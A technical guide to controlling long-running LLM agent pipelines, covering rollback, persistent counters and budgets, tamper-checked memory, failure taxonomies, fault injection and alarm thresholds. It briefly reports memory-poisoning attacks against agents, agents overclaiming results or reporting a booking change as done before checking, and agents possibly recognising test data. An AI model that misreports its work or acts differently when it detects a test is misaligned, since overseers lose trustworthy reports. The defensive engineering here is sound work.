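*State-Aware Runtime for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* treats the model's next context as part of the state that recovery must restore. A short note about the failure is enough, such as "The file labelled 2025 contains the 2024 report. Use another copy and check the title page." The context shouldn't include the whole failed conversation, because the model might imitate it.

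Restoring counters causes a different problem. Suppose Norvane's limit is five rejections and code saved a checkpoint after the second. If each rollback also resets the counter to 2, the writer and reviewer get three more rejections each time, and the loop can continue forever. The same can happen if a rollback resets the record of how much money the run has spent.

Wu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Does Not Compose*, avoid this in LoopHarness, a control system for agents that work through many tasks without supervision. A rollback restores memory but never returns the counters to their earlier values. One counter tracks the number of irreversible actions that lacked authorization or came with evidence of an attack. When that number reaches a budget B, the loop stops and a person takes over.

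Code reads the counter after each task, so the count can slightly exceed the budget. If at most m irreversible actions can happen between two readings, the total is at most

B + m − 1

because the last reading below the budget was B − 1 or less, and at most m actions followed it. With B = 3 and m = 2, the limit is four, however long the agent runs. If a rollback could lower the counter, this proof would fail.

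LoopHarness also checks saved memory before every iteration. The entries form a chain like the one in Seck's review log, but with a secret key, so an attacker can't recompute it. Each checkpoint protects the length of the memory log and the counters in the same way. If the check fails, the software returns to the latest checkpoint that passes, or stops if there is none. LoopHarness also looks for entries whose trust level has risen without a signed authorization. The check can't detect whether entries added since the last checkpoint have been removed.

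Wu and colleagues measured the effect by removing one component at a time, with 200 runs for each kind of attack. Attacks on stored memory succeeded in none of the runs with the complete system and in 96 per cent of runs without the memory checks. Attacks that exploited missing limits on repeated work succeeded in 0.5 per cent of runs with the complete system and in 97 per cent without the component that enforces budgets and limits.

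The size of these effects is partly due to the experiment's design, because the researchers built each attack to target a particular component. They did not test resetting a counter alone, so the case for persistent counters rests mainly on the proof. LoopHarness also has no safe way to clear its record of risk after a serious warning. When an attacker's only aim was to trigger that record, no run finished all its work. A builder who copies LoopHarness should let an authorised person clear a warning and log the decision.

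For Norvane, code should treat the parts of the state differently:

| Restore from the checkpoint | Keep at the current value |
|---|---|
| Position in the pipeline | Counters for steps, rejections, spending and rollbacks |
| Drafts and the working list of figures | The log of outside effects and their idempotency keys |
| The selection of claims in the prompt | Notes on failed attempts |
| Tasks waiting for an agent | Approvals that the run has already used |

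The last entry on the right prevents one approval from authorising two payments. *Always-On Agents* lists duplicate effects and the return of used-up authority as failures that can follow a restart.

### Choosing the checkpoint

The most recent checkpoint is the right one only if the error arose after it. When a check finds an error several stages later, the pipeline can use this procedure:

1. Block new outside actions and save the current state, which contains the evidence about the error.
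2. Follow the wrong claim back through its sources to the first wrong record. For Norvane, this is the mislabelled file.
3. Decide whether to go back at all. If only a few claims depend on the error, it is easier to withdraw them and continue. Here, nearly every figure does.
4. Choose the latest checkpoint from before the first wrong record. Run the check that found the error on this checkpoint too, because the earlier checks missed it.
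5. List the outside effects since that checkpoint, with the claims that led to each. The market study is still useful, so the pipeline keeps it. The email asked about the wrong year, so a person has to approve a correction.
6. Run the necessary compensations, latest first. Then restore the checkpoint and add a note about the failure.
7. Raise the rollback counter by one and resume. If the counter has reached its limit, send the run to a person instead.

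Step 5 is possible only if code recorded the reason for each outside action when it happened.

Sometimes the records don't show where the error began. If code can run the check on saved states, it can find the first bad checkpoint by testing the middle one, then the middle of the half that must contain it, and so on. With 16 checkpoints, the last of which contains the error, this takes four tests. It works only if the error stays in the state once it has appeared.

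If no automatic test exists, the builder has to weigh lost work against the risk of not going back far enough. Let r be the cost of redoing the work from a checkpoint, p the probability that the checkpoint already contains the error, and L the cost of finding the error again later. The expected cost is

r + p × L

Here is an invented example with L = $10:

| Return to | r | p | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
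| End of the analysis | $1 | 0.5 | $6 |
| End of the research | $3 | 0.1 | $4 |
| Start of the run | $8 | 0 | $8 |

Returning to the end of the research is the best choice here. If a second failure could lead to another wrong email to the company, L might be $100 instead, and starting again would cost the least.

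## Testing the controls and setting their thresholds

Every control in the Norvane pipeline takes resources to run, and most can stop work that was going well. Before testing any control, a builder should find out which failures the pipeline has.

### Counting failures by type

The best-known list of failure types is the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which Mert Cemri and colleagues at UC Berkeley published in 2025. They read 150 traces (complete records of runs) without preset categories and sorted the failures into 14 types. Three annotators then labelled small sets of traces and refined the definitions together. Their agreement reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. A model then used the finished list to label more than 1,600 traces from seven agent frameworks.

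| Failure type | Share of all failure labels |
|---|---|
| Repeated steps | 15.7% |
| Not recognising when to stop | 12.4% |
| Incorrect verification | 9.1% |
| No or incomplete verification | 8.2% |
| Stopping too early | 6.2% |

The 15.7 per cent for repeated steps in the first row is a share of all labels, not of runs, because one run can have several labels. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) uses the same 14 types but reports the share of conversations with each kind of failure, so its figures for the three categories (88.2, 67.8 and 58.8 per cent) can't be compared with those in the table.

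The MAST figures also come from old agents. *MASIF* (2026) reuses 1,048 of the traces, and the models it lists are mainly GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Relabelling such traces with a newer model improves the labels but provides no evidence about newer agents.

Newer agents seem to fail differently from those in MAST. *CLI-Universe* (2026) labelled failures of Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro on computer terminal tasks. Verification problems, including stopping too early, made up 47 to 60 per cent of each model's failures, while repeated steps made up at most 7 per cent. For a much smaller model, repeated steps made up 23 per cent. The results differ from MAST partly because the tasks are different, and partly because when one type of failure becomes rarer, the shares of all the others rise. But in *Blind Spots* (2026), which counts how many failed runs show each type,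 repeated steps were among the most frequent problems for every model, including GLM-5.2.

Repetition may not be a failure. *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail* (Sebin, Jha and colleagues, 2026) applied MAST to 310 runs in which agents diagnosed faults in computer systems. More than 90 per cent of the successful runs by the model Kimi-K2 contained repeated steps, often because the agent was checking whether a service had stabilised. A detector that stopped every run with a repeated step would have stopped nearly all of Kimi-K2's successful runs. Incorrect verification was the failure type that best separated Gemini-3-Flash's failed runs from its successful ones.

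So published shares of each failure type can suggest what to look for, but builders need counts from their own pipeline. The sample should include runs that ended normally, since *MAESTRO* (2026) found that 75 per cent of failures in its tests gave no error signal. The categories should also cover failures that MAST doesn't, since *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) found that 63 per cent of the failures it collected from GitHub projects had no matching MAST type.

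Two people should label part of the sample independently, because the agreement of 0.88 is hard to reproduce. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), two experienced annotators reached a kappa of 0.66 on 200 runs. Agreement on where a run went wrong is lower still. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), all three annotators marked only 16.2 per cent of the steps that at least one of them marked as a failure. *Annotrace* (Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that proposes a first set of labels from a builder's own traces and measures agreement between any two annotators, human or model.

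### Replaying recorded runs

The first test of a new control is to run recorded runs through it without calling any model. For Norvane's loop detector, code hashes each recorded draft and records where the detector would have triggered. This takes minutes and shows which successful runs the detector would have interrupted.

If a control only stops runs, you can test most of its effect by replaying recorded runs, because a stopped run has no next step. If the recorded run went on to produce a correct report, the stop would have lost that report. If it looped until it reached a limit, the stop would have saved the money spent after that point.

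But replay can't show how an agent would have reacted to a warning, a blocked call or a new task. Suppose the detector fires at draft 3. The recorded draft 4 contains "rose 9 per cent", but the writer produced it without a warning in its prompt. With one, it might have cut the sentence, made up a source or changed nothing. The first intervention could have changed everything after it, so later alarms in the same recording don't count.

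The builder can test how the live models react to the warning by restoring the state at draft 3 in a sandbox and letting them continue from there, say ten times with the warning and ten times without.

For the same reason, we can't reliably judge from a recorded run which controls would have helped. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had Claude read 95 failed runs and decide which kinds of control could have caught each error. In 72 per cent of the runs, something in the trace had contradicted the error before the failure, and in 88 per cent of those cases no agent acted on it. Restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in only 35 runs. These results are a good reason to test evidence checks before testing rollback, but nobody reran the tasks with the controls in place.

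*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) compares a human reader's labels of where runs went wrong with the agent's own probability of success at each point. The reader, working carefully, located a mistake in 23 of 30 failed runs. Only two of these labels fell in the interval where the chance of success collapsed, and ten came after the point of no return. If a builder counts every alarm before the labelled mistake as a success, some of those alarms may therefore have come too late to save the run.

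### Injecting known faults

Real loops may be too rare to test a detector on. If 1 per cent of runs loop, it takes about 2,000 runs to collect 20 looping ones, so the builder should also create failures on purpose.

| Fault | How to inject it at Norvane | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| A false figure | Code changes $48 million to $58 million in the researcher's output | The gate rejects the claim before the analyst uses it |
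| A tool that always fails | Every search returns an error | Retries stop at their limit, and the list doesn't say "no source found" |
| A reviewer that never approves | Code replaces the reviewer and rejects every draft | The run reaches a person within the rejection limit |
| A write that changes nothing | The memory reports success but keeps the old figure | A later read finds the old figure before the writer relies on the new one |
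| A broken checker | The gate's source lookup times out | The claim stays "unverified" |

The third fault needs three versions: the same objection each time, two alternating objections, and a new objection to every draft. The hash comparison should miss the last version, which therefore tests whether the limit works by itself. Each control also needs a test with the others switched off, because a working detector may otherwise hide a broken limit.

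Singh and Pawar's 346 wrong figures were an example of the first fault. For a fair comparison, only the fault should change. *AgentCheck* (2026) describes a tool that corrupts one tool response and holds the rest constant. The developer then adds a fix and reruns the agent against the same fault. The injector in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) attaches a header to every false response, which helps separate test data from real data. The builder should keep such a header out of the model's prompt, because the agent could use it to recognise the test.

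An agent may repeat an injected error because it hasn't yet seen the evidence against it. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested five agent configurations in 1,191 runs with injected faults. In one fault, a tool confirmed a change to a flight booking but left the booking as it was. The agent could discover this by rereading the booking, but some did so only after telling the customer that the change had gone through.

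In 44 runs across the study's four faults, the agent relied on the false information and also saw evidence against it. It saw that evidence before first using the affected information in only 17 of these runs, and afterwards in the other 27. An agent that sees the evidence too late needs a rule that makes it read the booking before it reports success, while an agent that saw the evidence in time and still got it wrong needs a separate check. A fault test should therefore record when the evidence arrived, as well as whether the error spread.

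One successful test proves little. In *Claw-Eval* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 solved 91.3 per cent of tasks at least once in three attempts, but only 75.2 per cent in all three. Even with 20 tests, a detector that catches 19 injected loops could plausibly have a true detection rate anywhere from 76 to 99 per cent. Injected loops also tend to be tidier than real ones, so the detection rate on real loops may be lower.

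### Running the control without letting it act

Next, the control runs on live work but only logs what it would have done. The existing bounds stay on during this trial because the control does not yet intervene.

The trial measures how often the control would interrupt healthy runs with today's models, tools and tasks. A person reads the flagged runs and decides which alarms were right. Missed loops are harder to find. If a detector misses 5 loops in 10,000 runs, a random sample of 300 unflagged runs will probably contain none of them. But a loop that nothing interrupts usually runs until it reaches a limit, so the builder can look for missed loops among the runs that ended that way. False claims leave no similar sign, so the builder can estimate how many got through only by checking a random sample of accepted reports.

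When the control first starts to intervene, it should do so at random. At each alarm, code could choose with equal probability whether to intervene or only log the alarm. Comparing the two groups of flagged runs shows the control's effect much more clearly than comparing all runs with and without it.

Suppose the detector flags 293 of 10,000 runs, and a warning would rescue 57 of these and harm none. Across all runs, the warning would raise completions by 0.57 percentage points. If 5,000 runs with the detector are compared with 5,000 without it, and about 80 per cent are completed, chance alone typically moves the difference by 0.8 points, so the benefit would be hard to distinguish from chance. Among the flagged runs alone, the same benefit is 19 points, and the typical chance variation is about 6. Withholding warnings by coin toss isn't suitable where a missed alarm could do serious harm,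 such as a second payment.

### How many alarms are real

The figure of 293 flagged runs comes from a detector that sounds very good. Suppose 1 per cent of 10,000 runs loop, and the detector catches 95 per cent of these and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the rest. It then raises

100 × 0.95 = 95 true alarms and 9,900 × 0.02 = 198 false alarms

Only 95 of 293 alarms, or 32 per cent, are real, because there are 99 healthy runs for every looping one. The result changes greatly with the share of runs that loop:

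| Runs that loop | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 10 | about 200 | 5% |
| 1% | 95 | 198 | 32% |
| 10% | 950 | 180 | 84% |

A detector tested on a set in which half the runs loop will look far better in testing than in use. IAL-Scan's 91.9 per cent precision, for instance, applies to the projects it scanned and might not hold for another collection.

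Changing the model can also shift the base rate. *CLASHarness* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.5 Flash reached a 20-step limit on 89 per cent of tasks, often because of search loops, while Gemini 3.7 Flash reached it on 41 per cent. A builder who switches between them should repeat the log-only trial.

Long runs add another problem, because a detector that checks every step gets many chances to be wrong. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent per step and independent steps, the chance of at least one false alarm in 200 steps is

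1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 18%

To keep the chance of a false alarm in a 200-step run at 2 per cent, the rate per step would have to be about 0.01 per cent. Real steps aren't independent. An agent that polls a slow service may trigger the same false alarm repeatedly, which concentrates the alarms in fewer runs. At a rate of 0.1 per cent per step, the chance can't exceed 200 × 0.1, or 20 per cent, however the steps depend on one another. Counting false alarms per run from the start is simplest.

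### Choosing a threshold

Whether 198 false alarms are too many depends on what each one costs. Let M be the extra cost of missing a loop compared with catching it, and F the cost of wrongly stopping a healthy run, including the time a person needs to look at it. If π is the share of runs that loop, d the detection rate and f the share of healthy runs that the detector stops, the expected cost per run is

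π(1 − d)M + (1 − π)fF

For Norvane, the threshold could be the number of times a draft returns to an earlier state before the detector stops the run. This example uses invented rates and again assumes 10,000 runs, of which 100 loop. F is $5.

| Returns before a stop | Loops caught | Healthy runs stopped | Total cost if M = $20 | Total cost if M = $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 8% | $3,980 | $4,160 |
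| 2 | 95% | 2% | $1,090 | $1,990 |
| 3 | 80% | 0.3% | $549 | $4,149 |
| 4 | 60% | 0.1% | $850 | $8,050 |
| No detector | 0% | 0% | $2,000 | $20,000 |

The detector should stop a run at the third return if a missed loop costs $20, and at the second if it costs $200. Moving from three returns to two catches 15 more loops but stops about 168 more healthy runs, so it is worthwhile only if missing a loop costs more than about 11 times as much as stopping a healthy run. When missed loops cost little, the strictest setting is worse than having no detector.

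The second row also shows that a detector can be worth using even when most of its alarms are false. Two-thirds are false here, but the detector saves $910 compared with having none, even at the lower value of M.

Both costs depend on other controls. A shared budget lowers M by capping what a loop can spend. Replacing the stop with a warning lowers F, because a healthy run can continue despite the warning. It therefore makes sense to warn early and stop a run only later. For an irreversible action, M may be so large that no detector can replace prior approval.

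The builder should choose the threshold on one set of runs and test it on another, because the setting that performs best on the first set usually does so partly by chance. The two sets should also contain different tasks, since ten runs of the same task may all trigger the same false alarm.

### Four figures to report

| Figure | How to calculate it | What it is easily confused with |
|---|---|---|
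| Verified completions per dollar | Runs whose result passed an outside check, divided by all spending, including failed runs, checks and people's time | Runs that ended as "accepted" |
| False stops | Healthy runs that a control stopped, divided by all healthy runs | The share of alarms that were false |
| Escaped false claims | False claims found in a random sample from accepted reports, divided by all claims in the sample | Claims that the gate rejected |
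| Successful recoveries | Recovery attempts that ended in a verified completion, divided by all attempts | Runs that resumed |

In the alarm example, the same 198 runs give a false-stop rate of 2 per cent and a false-alarm share of 68 per cent. If a report labels its figure only "false positives", readers can't tell which of the two it is.

Completions per dollar should be reported with the total number of completions, because a control can raise the ratio just by abandoning difficult tasks. For example, if a control cuts spending from $20,000 to $18,000 and verified completions from 8,000 to 7,900, the ratio improves from 0.40 to 0.44, but 100 fewer customers get a report.

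Outputs are worth sampling for unverified claims that the controls missed, even when the pipeline uses a recent model. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) found overclaiming in 77 of 100 research runs by Claude Sonnet 5. Retrying after an alarm may not fix the error. Wang, Wen and colleagues found that something flagged a problem in 31 per cent of the failed runs they examined, but no response removed the error. Because they examined only failed runs, these results can't show how often recoveries work.

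Tests also need a fixed rule for counting runs with missing records. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) counts runs without a usable trace as failures in its overall results but excludes them when calculating the share of each failure type. This is reasonable as long as both totals are reported.

### What the Praxa figures measured

In *When Agent Metrics Measure Different Things*, Creadore and Woakz (2026) audited the records of Praxa, an AI system that selects and calls tools, and found three figures that were arithmetically correct but easy to misread.

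The first was a test report with zero "gating failures", although 27 of its 139 cases had failed. The software gate exempted failures that the developers already knew about, and all 27 were exempt. The 63 older cases all passed, which raised the overall pass rate to 81 per cent. Only 49 of the other 76 passed, or 64 per cent. None of the cases called a model, so neither rate measures how often Praxa completes a user's task.

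The second was a field called latency. Across 8,395 recorded tool calls, the slowest 1 per cent appeared to take at least 24.9 days. Among calls that the server detected finishing, the slowest 1 per cent took at least 38 seconds. The long times came from calls that a user's device had started but never reported back on. When the software eventually closed such a call, it stored the time since the start, up to the largest number the field could hold.

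Even after deleting the 121 entries at that maximum, the slowest 1 per cent of recorded times are all over five days, because other abandoned calls remain. Another 448 calls had no recorded time. Among calls the server had logged as finished, 98.6 per cent of the recorded times were 30 seconds or less. If finished calls with no recorded time are included, the share could be anywhere from 92.8 to 98.7 per cent, depending on the missing values.

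The third figure was for a method that shortens a conversation's history. It cut the input of the next model call by 94.4 per cent, from 10,695 tokens to 600. The call that triggered the shortening also used tokens, so the saving across both calls was 46.5 per cent. Together, the two calls took 28 per cent longer than before. These results come from a single conversation, and the total cost is unknown.

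The audit covers one private system, so it can't show how common such mix-ups are. It is also not an outside review, since Creadore has a Praxa email address. Creadore and Woakz propose storing a description with every measurement: what counts as one case, which cases are eligible, which events start and end the clock, who reported the result, and which versions of the model and the scoring code were in use. They haven't tested whether this prevents errors, and the 264 test scenarios they supply are all marked as not run.

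The Norvane table of states already makes some of these distinctions. A report that takes three days may spend 20 minutes with the agents and the rest in the "waiting for a person" state. If code records the two times separately, the team can see that a faster model would do little to shorten the delay.
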